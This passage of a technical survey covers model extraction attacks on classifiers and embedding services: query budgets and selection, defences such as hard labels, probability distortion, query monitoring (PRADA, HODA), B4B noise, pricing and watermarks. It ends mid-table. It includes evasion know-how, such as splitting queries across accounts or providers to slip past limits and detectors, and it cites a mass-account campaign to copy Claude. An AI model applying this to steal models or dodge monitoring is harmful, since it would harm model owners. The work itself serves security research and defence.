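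How an attacker uses the victim's answers can matter as much as how many it gets. Truong and colleagues trained their substitute to match the victim's logits, which they recovered from its probabilities. With the same 20 million queries, a substitute trained on the KL divergence reached only 76.7% accuracy, 11 points less. Zhu, Hu and colleagues found a similar effect in *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024), using 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as queries. They divided the logits by a temperature of 100, which makes matching probabilities almost the same as matching logits, and did most of the training on shrunken pictures. Their substitute reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for a Knockoff Nets attack and 95.0% for the victim.

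An attacker with few queries therefore has a reason to match logits even without caring about features. If the distillation results carry over, matching logits would also preserve more of the victim's feature geometry, but neither paper examined features.

### Near and far inputs

Truong and colleagues also tested how much the source of real pictures matters. They attacked their CIFAR-10 victim with three other datasets and reported the best accuracy they reached with each. Pictures from CIFAR-100, which comes from the same larger collection as CIFAR-10, gave 93.5%. House numbers gave 66.6%, and handwritten digits gave 37.2%.

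Random noise was enough to copy the house-number classifier, which has an easier task, to 84% accuracy. The copy learned to read digits without any photographs, so it could have learned what fur or foliage looks like only if the victim's outputs on noise somehow conveyed it. This illustrates why accuracy on the victim's task is a poor guide to a copy's features.

How far the query images are from the training data also depends on the victim. ImageNet was not the source of CIFAR-10, but both contain many animals and vehicles. Zhu and colleagues used only 100,000 ImageNet photographs to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier, a two-hundredth of the budget for generated pictures, and the copy reached 94.4% accuracy. With the same number of photographs, their copy of a CIFAR-100 classifier reached 72.3%, compared with the victim's 77.3%.

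Pictures close to the victim's training data get the most informative answers, but they also limit the substitute to subjects the victim already covers. These tests can't detect this drawback, which matters to an attacker who wants the features. An attacker who copies a bird classifier to get features for insects might do better to include some insects among the queries, even if the victim's answers to them are vague.

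### A hundred queries

*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* uses far fewer queries, at most 100, and receives only hard labels. One of its victim models classifies physicists into five fields using a graph that links co-authors. A hundred labels from this model contain at most 232 bits, while the substitute's extractor has more than a million weights. So few labels can place a few boundaries in an existing feature space but contribute little to learning that space.

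The attacker therefore obtains an extractor without querying the victim. If the classifier has to handle nodes that were absent during training, an extractor with random weights is often good enough. If the whole graph is available from the start, the attacker trains the extractor on it without labels. The attacker then freezes the extractor and spends every query on training the head.

The table compares this with training the whole substitute on the victim's outputs. Each attack used 100 queries, and the extractors in the last two columns had random weights.

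| Data | Victim | Whole network, random queries | Head only, random queries | Head only, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 94.8% | 47.0% | 76.9% | 82.5% |
| Physicists | 96.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% | 91.2% |
| Products bought together | 93.0% | 81.2% | 85.0% | 86.8% |

An earlier method needed about 5,000 queries and the victim's feature vectors to reach similar accuracy on the physicists graph. Freezing the extractor helped on that graph only when the queries were selected rather than random. With random queries, training the whole network worked better by about 4 points.

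With only ten queries, training the extractor on the graph helped a lot. On a network of scientific papers linked by citations, a substitute trained only on the ten answers reached 39.1%. A self-trained extractor with a new head reached 52.7%, or 57.7% with selected queries, while the victim reached 83.3%.

These attacks copy a classifier efficiently but don't steal its features. The extractor is frozen before the first query, so it is no more useful for a new task after 100 answers than it was before. The same is true of grey-box attacks that extract a head on an unchanged public extractor, which take about twice as many queries as the extractor has features.

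### Choosing which inputs to send

Choosing queries carefully can greatly reduce the number an attacker needs. Suppose a victim classifier labels every number between 0 and 1 as "low" or "high", and the attacker wants to find the cut-off to within 0.001. With random queries, this takes on the order of 1,000, because most land far from the cut-off, where the attacker could already guess the answer. If the attacker instead queries the midpoint of the remaining interval each time, the interval halves with every query and the search takes ten.

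In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) point out that an attacker is in the same position as an active learner, an algorithm that chooses which examples to have labelled. The number of queries needed to find a flat boundary in d dimensions to within an error of ε grows roughly as d/ε with random inputs and as d log(1/ε) with chosen ones, under some assumptions about the data. They extracted most such boundaries with 9 cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices.

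The halving trick works because the attacker knows the shape of the boundary and needs to find only its position. A deep network's boundary has no simple known shape, and the inputs the network is least certain about are often irrelevant to its task. A bird classifier may be very unsure about a picture of a bus, but the attacker would learn little from its answer about how it classifies birds.

Orekondy and colleagues built an adaptive attack that learned from earlier answers which categories of photograph to draw from next. Rewarding uncertain answers worked poorly, so they rewarded confident ones, which pointed to the victim's subject. When the pool of 2.2 million pictures included the victim's own training set, the attack on the bird classifier needed 10,000 queries to match what random selection achieved with 60,000. Without those pictures, the gain was much smaller. With photographs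 from another public collection, the attack reached 57% accuracy on birds with about two thirds of the queries random selection needed. On the eye scans, it did slightly worse than random selection with two of the three pools, because the victim was confident about every picture and so its confidence didn't show which categories to choose.

The graph study directly compared rules for choosing which nodes to query. Its own rule groups the nodes into 100 clusters by their features and queries the node nearest the centre of each. The accuracies below are for 100 queries, and the second dataset is a co-author graph of computer scientists.

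| Nodes queried | Physicists | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to each cluster's centre | 91.2% | 78.4% |
| Random | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| Smallest gap between the top two classes | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| Farthest from the nodes already chosen | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Most uncertain overall | 56.4% | 57.9% |

Choosing typical nodes from every region beat random selection by 4 to 5 points. Focusing on the most uncertain nodes did 16 to 30 points worse than random, and picking the nodes farthest from those already chosen did 9 to 20 points worse, perhaps because it tends to select outliers.

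The gain shrinks further when random queries already cover the relevant inputs. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to favour ImageNet classes with names similar to those of the victim model's classes, which added 0.37 points over random sampling at 100,000 queries. *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested attacks on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++, and found that active learning improved query efficiency only marginally and sometimes reduced it.

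All of these rules select queries for copying the victim's labels. A rule for stealing features would have to select inputs that reveal new directions in the victim's feature space, and those inputs might be quite different.

### Why budgets are hard to compare

Query budgets rarely mean the same thing in different papers. In their review of 47 papers, Oliynyk and colleagues distinguish the query budget, a limit researchers set, from the number of queries an attack needs before its results stop improving. Papers often use the terms interchangeably, so a reported budget of 50,000 queries may be far more than the attack needed.

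The attacks also make different assumptions about the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues sorted the attacks by the images the attacker has, the outputs the victim returns and whether the attacker's network shares the victim's architecture. This gives 24 combinations, and they consider two attacks comparable only if both belong to the same one. No combination contains more than 11 papers, and a quarter contain none.

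Four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers show how little the query count explains:

| Attack | Queries | Victim | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 pictures | 50,000 | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| Zhu and colleagues, ImageNet pictures | 100,000 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Truong and colleagues, generated pictures | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
| The same method, rerun by Zhu and colleagues | 20 million | 95.0% | 40.6% |

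The last two rows differ by 47 points, even though the method and query budget are the same. The victims had different architectures, which may account for some of the gap. Truong and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to its settings, and they did not count the queries they used to tune it. They had the same trouble with a rival attack, and could not get its copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier above 45.6% accuracy, far below the published figure.

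Query counts are somewhat easier to compare when divided by the size of the victim's training set. Oliynyk and colleagues found that most attacks used between 0.01 and 1 query per training picture, while attacks that used generated pictures usually needed more than 100. The 60,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues used amounted to ten per training picture for the bird classifier but fewer than two for the eye-scan classifier.

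The same attack can give very different results on different services. On one set of facial expressions, Liang and colleagues reached a fidelity of 84.0% with Microsoft's service and 63.5% with Amazon's. Amazon's service sorts expressions into eight classes, while the others use seven.

Most published query budgets may also be unrealistic. Most of the experiments that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed used up to 50,000 queries, often more than 10,000. They cite a survey of deployed systems in which most models could not be queried from outside, and some allowed fewer than 100 or 1,000 queries. Unlimited access was still the second most common answer. Owners can also limit or monitor queries.

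### Whether features level off before fidelity

Apparently no published experiment has attacked a closed classifier at several query budgets and measured both fidelity and how useful the stolen features are for a new task. The nearest evidence comes from an attack on an embedding service, where *StolenEncoder*'s features were within 1.5 points of the victim's on traffic signs after 2,500 queries. That experiment did not measure fidelity, and each query returned a whole feature vector.

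The number of queries needed probably depends on the substitute's initial weights. A pretrained network already has useful features before the first query, so its accuracy on a new task may barely change while its fidelity to the victim rises over tens of thousands of queries. Accuracy on the new task could even fall, because the substitute may lose detail that other tasks need as it groups examples more tightly by the victim's classes. Kornblith and colleagues found this effect in ordinary classifiers.

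A substitute that starts from random weights is more likely to show the opposite pattern. It can learn the top labels of an easy task quickly, as the attack with random noise did, and still have features that are of little use on other tasks. More queries might then improve the features long after fidelity has stopped rising, particularly if the attacker matches logits and keeps adding new kinds of pictures. The bird experiment suggests that extra queries might not help much under a KL loss.

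A researcher could measure how transfer depends on the number of queries without making more queries than an ordinary attack. They would train a substitute on the classifier's first 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 answers, and each time measure its fidelity and fit a probe for a new task. They would also have to train a second network on the same pictures without the answers, because more pictures alone can improve features, as they did in the *StolenEncoder* control.

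## Defences that make extraction harder

An owner can return less information about each input, distort the probabilities, train the classifier so that its outputs are poor training data for a copy, look for suspicious queries, or limit queries and charge for them. These defences all aim to make the copy worse, whereas a watermark only helps to prove the theft afterwards. Researchers usually judge such a defence by the copy's accuracy on the original classifier's task, which is a suitable measure when the attacker wants to copy the service. An attacker who wants the features discards the copy's classification head, so a defence that degrades only the head does little to stop them.

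### Poor labels, useful features

*Extracted BERT Model Leaks More Information than You Think!* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested how several defences affected both the labels and the features of copies made using only the victim's predictions. The victims were BERT classifiers that sorted news stories and blog posts by topic and customer reviews by rating. The attacker started from public BERT and queried each victim with as many texts as it had been trained on, taken from other collections. The researchers then trained a small network on the copy's features to predict which of five people a news story named, or the age group and gender of a blogger or reviewer, none of which the victim classified.

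The MostLeast defence gives the most likely class a probability of 0.50001, the least likely class 0.49999 and every other class zero. The top class stays the same, but a substitute trained on these probabilities learns to rate the least likely class almost as highly as the most likely one. Another defence, reverse sigmoid, lowers the classifier's reported confidence and adds noise to the probabilities of the other classes. The table shows the results for news. The last column is an F1 score, which reaches 100 when a classifier finds every mention of a person and raises no false alarms.

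| Defence | Service's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | People named, from copy's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 72.0% | 84.2 |
| Hard labels | 80.0% | 69.1% | 77.5 |
| Mild noise | 79.4% | 71.6% | 87.4 |
| Strong noise | 65.1% | 69.1% | 88.3 |
| Reverse sigmoid | 80.0% | 71.6% | 87.8 |
| MostLeast | 80.0% | 48.0% | 82.1 |

MostLeast cut the copy's accuracy by 24 points but the score from its features by only 2. The difference was larger on blog posts, where the copy's accuracy at classifying topics fell from 88.2% to 48.3%, while the accuracy of the network that used its features to identify age and gender fell only from 65.7% to 65.6%. Strong noise harmed the service more than the copy, probably because a customer gets one noisy answer for each text, while the copy averages the noise over thousands of answers.

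These scores don't show that the useful information came from the victim, because He et al. did not train BERT on the same texts without the victim's answers, which might also have raised its score. They compared the copies with public BERT as downloaded and with always guessing the most common value, and neither baseline scored above 50.1 on the people in the news. On customer reviews, the copy's features gave 63.1%, barely above the stronger baseline's 61.9%. The experiment does show that a copy's accuracy doesn't reliably indicate whether a defence has made its features less useful.

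### Returning less

The simplest defence is to return only the top class. How much this hinders an attacker who copies the classifier's labels depends on the queries. Ullah and Khojasteh (*ADS-C*, 2026) gave the attacker the victim's training images without their labels, while Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (*HODA*, 2022) used photographs from TinyImageNet as queries.

| Victim and queries | Victim | Copy from probabilities | Copy from hard labels |
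|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, own pictures | 92.7% | 81.4% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100, own pictures | 71.2% | 47.3% | 47.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 94.4% | 78.9% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 76.4% | 60.4% | 32.9% |

Returning only the top label, without probabilities, does little to hinder an attacker who queries with images like the victim's training data, because a classifier is nearly certain about such images. Ullah and Khojasteh's CIFAR-10 victim typically gave its top class a probability above 0.99999, so its outputs were already almost hard labels. A victim usually spreads its probability more widely on unfamiliar images, so hiding the probabilities hinders the attacker more, especially when there are a hundred classes.

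The first two rows also reflect how the attacker trained the substitute, which was by minimising KL divergence, a loss that gives tiny probabilities almost no weight. When Ullah and Khojasteh softened the CIFAR-100 victim's output probabilities with a temperature of 4, the substitute gained 4.7 points, so the tiny probabilities held useful information. An attacker who receives them unrounded can soften them without the owner's help. Owners who soften their outputs to try to hide information may make copying easier.

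Returning only hard labels, without probabilities, seems to give text classifiers little protection. *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019) reports that copies of BERT-based services lost very little accuracy when made without the probabilities. In *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), copies of a medical image classifier that were trained using unrelated images did slightly better with hard labels (40.2%) than with probabilities (37.1%).

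The evidence on features comes from a single row in He and colleagues' table. Hard labels lowered the news score by almost 7 points, more than any other defence, but lowered the blog and review scores by less than one. This defence hurts customers who need the classifier's confidence scores. For example, a clinic that sends doubtful scans to a doctor can't identify them from labels alone.

Rounding and returning only the top few classes are milder defences. Rounding barely lowered the accuracy of Orekondy and colleagues' copies, and no one seems to have probed the features of copies made with and without it. Returning only the top five of 100 classes hides most of the gaps between logits for any one photograph, so the attacker needs more queries to observe the same feature directions. The maximum is still 99 directions, because different photographs bring different classes into the top five.

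A defence has much more information to hide when a service returns embeddings rather than class predictions. Rounding every number in the embeddings to one decimal place did not stop *StolenEncoder*, whose copies remained nearly as useful for new tasks as the victim encoder. *Refine, Discriminate and Align* (2023) also found that rounding barely affected either the service or the copy, and that adding noise harmed the service more than the copy.

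### Distorting the probabilities

A subtler defence leaves the top class unchanged and falsifies the rest of the output. Ullah and Khojasteh's version, ADS-C, adapts a method for language models. The owner trains a small stand-in for the thief's network and uses it to estimate, for each photograph and class, whether raising that class's probability would make a network trained on the outputs worse. The service multiplies this estimate, Δ, by a strength setting, λ, and adds the result to the logarithm of the class's true probability. It then converts the sums back into probabilities that add up to 1.

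With one strength for all inputs, the method was worse than useless. At λ = 0.5 on CIFAR-100 the copy lost 5.9 points and the service itself lost 12.2, because the distortion pushed wrong classes to the top wherever the victim had been unsure. ADS-C therefore sets a separate limit for each input:

λ(x) = min over rivals j of (z_t − z_j − m) / (Δ_j − Δ_t),

where z_t is the top class's logit, z_j a rival's, and m a small reserve, set at 0.05. The minimum covers only rivals that the distortion helps, and the result can't go below zero or above the strength the owner asked for.

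Take the sparrow photograph with logits of 6, 3, −1 and −2, and suppose each unit of λ brings eagle 2 closer to sparrow, car 10 closer and truck 4 closer. The three limits are 2.95/2 = 1.48, 6.95/10 = 0.695 and 7.95/4 = 1.99. The service uses 0.695 and returns:

| | Sparrow | Eagle | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.951 | 0.047 | 0.0009 | 0.0003 |
| Returned | 0.464 | 0.093 | 0.441 | 0.003 |

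The defence keeps the label correct, but a copy trained on the victim's outputs learns false similarities, for example that sparrows look like cars. At the highest strength tested, the defence lowered the copy's accuracy from 81.4% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10, from 47.3% to 30.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 47.8% to 34.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. The copy and the victim agreed on 52% of CIFAR-10 pictures, down from 83%. The victim's accuracy did not change.

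Ullah and Khojasteh say the defence has no downside for honest users, which is true only for those who read just the label. The customer in the example sees 46% confidence instead of the classifier's 95%, and a car as the second most likely class. A thief can also ignore the probabilities and train on the labels. *D-ADD* (2025) raises this objection against every defence that preserves the top class, and Ullah and Khojasteh's control confirms it, since a copy trained on the defended service's labels alone does exactly as well as one trained on the undefended service's labels. Against an attacker who knows about the defence, ADS-C and MostLeast protect no better than returning hard labels, which at least don't mislead anyone.

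Neither accuracy nor agreement measures the quality of the copy's features. ADS-C distorts the relations between classes, which an attacker would want in order to reproduce the victim's geometry. It could well spoil the features of a copy trained on the false probabilities, although the result for MostLeast from He and colleagues is a reason not to assume this.

### Training the victim to teach badly

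The owner can also build the distortion into the classifier. Ma and colleagues proposed the best-known early method, Nasty Teacher, in 2021. In outline, it trains the victim to minimise

L = H(y, p) − ω KL(p, a),

where y is the true label, p the victim's probabilities and a those of an ordinary network trained for the same task. The first term keeps the victim's labels right. The second pushes its probabilities away from normal ones, and ω sets the balance.

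In He and colleagues' later test, the method lowered the services' accuracy by at most about one point and did not stop the copying. The copies lost 0.6 points on news, 2.6 on blog posts and 0.9 on reviews. Scores from the copies' features changed by about one point or less.

A newer method trains against a simulated thief. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, replace the original classifier v with a new one, d, that solves

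min over d, max over s of E[L(v(x), d(x))] − λ E[L(s(x̃), d(x̃))].

Here L is a loss that grows as two models' outputs diverge, s is the simulated thief's substitute, x is a training image and x̃ is a cropped, flipped or recoloured version of one. The first term keeps d close to the original on ordinary images. The second favours a d whose outputs s fails to match. Training alternates between a few steps that move s towards copying d and one step that changes d to increase s's loss while keeping d's outputs useful.

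Cheng and colleagues train three such classifiers, each with a different architecture, and return the average of their probabilities. They vary the architecture because a thief copied a single defended network best by using one of the same architecture.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | CIFAR-100, undefended | CIFAR-100, MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated pictures, probabilities | 87.4% | 40.7% | 58.7% | 15.3% |
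| Generated pictures, hard labels | 84.7% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 55.8% |
| Real photographs (Knockoff Nets) | 85.4% | 54.9% | 53.0% | 28.8% |

The first row shows drops of 47 and 43 points, but an attacker can choose a more effective method. The best attack in the table reached 87.4% on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier and 71.0% on the defended one, a loss of 16 points. On CIFAR-100 the loss was 17 points. As with ADS-C, the hard labels reveal most of what the defence is meant to hide, although MISLEADER makes even those labels harder to learn from.

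Honest users lose no accuracy. The averaged classifiers scored 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and 78.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 94.9% and 76.7% for the originals. However, the owner has to train three networks against simulated thieves and run all three for every query.

Cheng and colleagues measured only the copy's accuracy on the victim's task, but the design should also make the victim's geometry harder to recover. The identifiability theorem requires outputs from one linear head on one set of features, but the defence returns an average of three networks' probabilities. Even if a copy matched these outputs perfectly, the theorem would not guarantee that its features were linearly related to those of any of the three networks. However, a thief who only wants features that work on a new task does not need that linear relation.

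### Watching for suspicious queries

Monitoring leaves the model's answers unchanged until an account looks suspicious. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early method of this kind, which measures the distance from each new query to the nearest of the same user's earlier queries. An honest user's distances should follow a bell curve, so the owner applies a standard test for that shape and flags the account when the fit is too poor. Juuti and colleagues reported that the method caught every earlier attack without a false alarm.

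Those attacks made their queries by altering a few starting pictures, which produces unnatural distances between queries that ordinary photographs don't produce. When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues retested PRADA on a CIFAR-10 classifier, it caught 94 to 97% of the attackers who altered pictures after 500 queries, but only 2 to 4% of those who sent photographs from other collections. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it caught none of the attackers who sent photographs, even after 1,000 queries. *D-ADD* also reports that PRADA misses attackers who send ordinary photographs.

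Sadeghzadeh and colleagues' own method, HODA, measures how hard each query is for the victim:

1. During training, the owner saves the classifier at several stages, for example after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 passes through the data.
2. Every saved version labels each incoming query. The query's hardness is the number of the first version, counting from 0, after which the label never changes again. A clear sparrow that all five versions call a sparrow scores 0. A picture that they label truck, car, truck, car, car scores 3.
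3. The owner keeps a tally of each user's scores and compares its shape with the tally for normal pictures, using 1 minus the correlation between them.
4. If the difference exceeds the largest found among 40,000 random sets of normal pictures, the owner treats the user as an attacker.

Most pictures that resemble the training data are easy to classify, but few attack pictures are. Using 11 saved versions of the classifier, HODA caught all the simulated attackers on both CIFAR classifiers within 100 queries, including those who sent ordinary photographs, and wrongly flagged about 2 in 10,000 honest users. The service needs to store only 11 numbers per user, but it must run 11 networks on each query.

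The honest users in that test sent pictures from the same dataset as the victim's training data, but real customers may not. A farmer who uses a bird classifier on blurred pictures from a field camera would send many hard queries, as an attacker does, so the false alarm rate on a real service could be much higher. The defence could also miss an attacker who already has pictures like the training data, because most of that attacker's queries would be easy. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues considered attackers who hide their queries among normal pictures. If nine in ten queries are normal, the attack needs ten times as many queries, but HODA then no longer reliably caught attacks that used photographs against the CIFAR-10 classifier.

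Nobody seems to have measured a copy's features after such a detector closed the account. That gap matters less for this kind of defence, because an attacker cut off after 100 queries can't learn anything more from later answers, whether about labels or features. The attacker still has the features of any pretrained model downloaded beforehand. Monitoring may even work particularly well against feature theft, because someone who wants features for many tasks has a reason to send unusually varied pictures.

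### Bucks for Buckets

*Bucks for Buckets (B4B)* (Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence for embedding services and tests it on stolen features. The defence relies on the observation that a customer with one task, such as sorting clothes, receives vectors from a small region of feature space, while a thief who wants the whole extractor needs vectors from most of it.

The service first estimates how much of the feature space each account's queries have covered. It uses locality-sensitive hashing, which puts nearby vectors into the same bucket with high probability. For example, it can draw 12 random flat boundaries through the space and record which side of each a vector lies on, giving 2¹² = 4,096 possible buckets. An account's coverage, c, is the share of buckets that contain at least one of its queries. If there were far more buckets, almost every query would land in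 a new one and coverage would merely count queries, while a simple task would fill them all if there were far fewer. After 50,000 queries, the ordinary tasks that Dubiński and colleagues tried filled less than 30% of the buckets. About 100,000 varied ImageNet photographs filled 80%.

The service then adds random noise to every vector it returns, with standard deviation

σ = λ (e^(ln(α/λ) · c/β) − 1).

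The owner chooses a coverage β that counts as too much and the noise α to apply there. A small λ keeps the noise negligible until coverage approaches β. With their settings of α = 1, β = 0.8 and λ = 0.000001, the formula gives:

| Coverage | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (σ) | 0.0002 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 1.0 |

At a σ of about 0.5, classifiers trained on the vectors did no better than guessing.

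The third part of the defence is meant to stop a thief from opening several accounts and sending a narrower range of pictures through each. Each account gets its own secret transformation of the vectors, such as a random affine map (a linear map plus a shift), a reordering of the numbers or some extra constant entries. A customer's classifier works as well as before, because a linear head can absorb an invertible map. But vectors from two accounts are no longer compatible, so the thief has to send some of the same pictures through both and learn a map from one space to the other. This uses up queries, and the learned map adds errors.

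Dubiński and colleagues tested the whole system on a ResNet-50 extractor trained on ImageNet without labels. The thief sent it ImageNet photographs. The scores are the accuracies of new heads on three tasks.

| User | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no defence | 90.4% | 75.5% | 91.2% |
| Honest, B4B | 90.2% | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| Thief, 50,000 queries, no defence | 65.2% | 63.1% | 88.5% |
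| Thief, 50,000 queries, B4B | 35.7% | 19.7% | 70.0% |
| Thief, 100,000 queries, no defence | 68.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
| Thief, 100,000 queries, B4B | 12.0% | 20.0% | 69.6% |
| Thief, six accounts, 100,000 queries in all, B4B | 26.6% | 24.3% | 70.5% |

The stolen features lost 19 to 43 points with 50,000 queries, while honest users lost about half a point at most. Adding the same noise for everyone can't produce this gap. In the comparison, noise with a σ of 0.1 lowered both sides' scores by less than a point, and a σ of 10 lowered both by at least 15.

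Under B4B, sending more queries made the stolen model less accurate, because the vectors returned for later queries were mostly noise. An attacker using two accounts with 50,000 queries each reached 39.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was better than with one account but far below the 68.1% reached without the defence. Adding more accounts lowered accuracy again. The experiment did not include a control model trained on the same photographs without the service, so the attacker might have reached the 70% it kept on clothing images without querying the victim at all.

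The figures for honest users are also limited to those who train a classifier on the vectors. An affine map can stretch feature space unevenly, changing which inputs are nearest neighbours. A customer who uses the vectors for search could therefore get different results from the same pictures, unless the owner uses only transformations that preserve distances, such as reordering the coordinates.

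Some of this would work for a classifier that returns only predictions. The server still computes a feature vector for every query, so it can track coverage without returning the vector. The owner would have to recalibrate the threshold, because honest users may differ less from one another than those of an embedding service. Every customer of a bird classifier, for example, sends images of many species, and training has already packed each species' vectors into a tight cluster. Vectors that fall between the clusters might be a better warning sign than the total number of buckets occupied.

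Adding noise is harder to adapt to classifiers. If the noise never changes the top class, the thief can use the hard labels instead, as with ADS-C. If it changes the top class, customers wrongly suspected of theft get incorrect answers. Charging or delaying accounts with high coverage would avoid both problems.

B4B's secret transformations, which guard against a thief pooling outputs from many accounts, would hardly work for a prediction service. Customers have to know which number belongs to "sparrow", and "sparrow" means the same in every account. A thief can therefore pool predictions from many accounts without learning a map between the accounts.

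*BESA* (2025) later weakened defences that alter an embedding service's vectors.

### Limits and prices

Limiting queries, like some other defences, can make a copied classifier much less accurate while barely changing what its features reveal. He et al. varied the number of texts that the attacker sent. Cutting it from the size of the blog classifier's training set to a tenth of that reduced the copy's accuracy from 88.2% to 36.8%, but the score for predicting age and gender from its features only went from 65.7% to 65.0%. On news, the copy made with the fewest queries had the most revealing features. Most of the information in those features probably came from public BERT, which a query limit can't withhold.

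A query limit can fail even when the copy only has to predict labels. On customer reviews, cutting the number of queries to a tenth lowered the copy's accuracy only from 85.2% to 80.0%. *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!* (2021) also found that small query budgets were often enough to extract text classifiers.

Charging per query costs attackers and honest customers alike, in proportion to use. At the prices that Orekondy and colleagues quote, 60,000 queries cost $60 to $120. The owner would have to charge $40 per 1,000 queries to make them cost as much as labelling CIFAR-10 by hand, which would be $2,400. A customer who sends a million photographs a month would then pay $40,000 instead of $1,000 to $2,000.

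Dubiński and colleagues suggest charging customers according to coverage, so that a customer with one narrow task pays little. Instead of charging money, the service could require customers to do computing work, wait or reserve disk space. Of the defences they describe, they tested only noise.

Limits and rising charges apply to each account, and an attacker can easily open many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats copying through many accounts as a current threat. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's disclosure of a campaign to copy its language model Claude, with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, which might never exceed a daily or monthly limit.

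A provider can look for links between its own accounts, but it can't see what the same person sends to its competitors. Suppose six companies sell bird classifiers and each allows 10,000 queries a month. An attacker who uses all six can get 60,000 answers a month without exceeding any limit. Splitting queries this way also avoids charges that rise with coverage. If the attacker sends water birds to one company, songbirds to another and so on, each company sees a customer with a narrow interest and charges the lowest rate.

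No published experiment seems to have tested this argument by comparing a copy made under one provider's limits with one made by spreading the same attack over several providers. *Killing One Bird with Two Stones* (Chen, He et al., 2021) does cite earlier work in which combining several victim models could produce a copy better than any of them. The six companies' answers would not fit together perfectly, and a substitute trained on all of them would not reproduce any one company's geometry, but this may not matter to an attacker who only wants useful features.

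Spreading queries across companies defeats only those defences that tolerate moderate use and respond when an account's total grows large, and it fails even against those if the companies share their customers' query records. Honest customers might object to that sharing more than to a higher price. With a flat price per query, the attacker pays the same total wherever the queries go. HODA needs only about 100 queries to judge an account, so six companies that all used it could each catch the attacker separately.

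## Proving that a feature extractor was copied

An owner who can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. If the whole classifier was copied, the owner can send the same photographs to both services and look for shared mistakes. This comparison doesn't work if the thief keeps only the feature extractor. Suppose someone copies a bird classifier, discards the head and trains a new head to grade feather damage as light, moderate or severe. These grades don't correspond to species, so the owner can't measure how often the two models agree.

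Jiang, Gao and colleagues point out in *ArmSSL* (2026) that the owner sees only the new head's outputs and often doesn't know the new task. Training for that task can also distort the features the owner would use as evidence. If the thief saw only the victim's predictions, the evidence must pass through those predictions into the substitute, and then through a head the owner has never seen. Researchers have tested some methods against each step, but apparently none against both in sequence.

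### Watermarks

A watermark is unusual behaviour that the owner trains into the victim, hoping that copies will inherit it. A common version works like this:

1. The owner makes a secret set of odd inputs, such as geometric patterns, and gives each a random class.
2. The owner trains the victim on these inputs along with the ordinary data, so that it memorises the random answers.
3. The owner registers the inputs and answers with a timestamp, to show later that they predate the dispute.
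4. The owner sends the inputs to a suspect service and counts the matching answers.

A ten-class model whose feature extractor was not copied should match about 5 of 50 random answers. The probability of it matching 14 or more is about 0.0003, so 14 matches would be strong evidence of copying.

Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, tested whether such watermarks survive copying. They tested small neural networks and hyperdimensional classifiers, including OnlineHD. A hyperdimensional classifier uses a fixed encoder to turn each input into a long vector (10,000 numbers in this study), then picks the class whose stored vector is most similar. The thief had pictures or recordings from the same source as the victim's training data, received hard labels for them, and trained a substitute from scratch.

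| Task and model | Fidelity | Victim's matches | Substitute's matches | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, neural network | 98.5% | 50.0 | 5.0 | 14 |
| Digits, OnlineHD | 95.0% | 49.3 | 4.3 | 14 |
| Spoken letters, neural network | 93.5% | 50.0 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Spoken letters, OnlineHD | 86.6% | 48.3 | 2.7 | 8 |

The watermark did not carry over to any substitute on any of the four datasets. Poursiami and colleagues explain that the thief's queries resembled ordinary data, so the thief never saw how the victim responds to the odd inputs. When the thief instead had the victim's file and continued training it, the watermark survived in the neural networks and in the two better hyperdimensional designs. This kind of watermark can therefore identify a stolen file but not a copy made by ordinary queries. The neural network results are more relevant here because a hyperdimensional classifier's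 encoder is fixed and contains no learned features to steal. The study did not test a change of task.

A watermark is more likely to survive copying if it relies on the same features as the main task. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, build one from a whole artificial class. The owner takes examples of several unrelated classes from outside the classifier's subject and gives them all one label. They amount to only 0.2 to 0.3% of the training data. After ordinary training, the owner fine-tunes the victim to minimise

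L = L_task − λ₁ L_similar + λ₂ L_spread.

L_task keeps the normal answers and the watermark label correct. L_similar measures how closely the average features of watermark and ordinary examples align in direction at several layers. Raising it makes a substitute that learns the ordinary task more likely to learn the watermark too. L_spread measures the distances between watermark examples along the directions that copying is expected to distort most. Lowering it keeps those examples in one cluster.

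To check a suspect, the owner counts how many watermark examples receive either the watermark label or one other label that the cluster tends to move to. Xiao and colleagues copied each victim with two query attacks, using queries that shared no classes with the watermark examples. They then tried to remove the watermark from the copies.

| Task | Unmarked model | Copies | Copies after removal attempt |
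|---|---|---|---|
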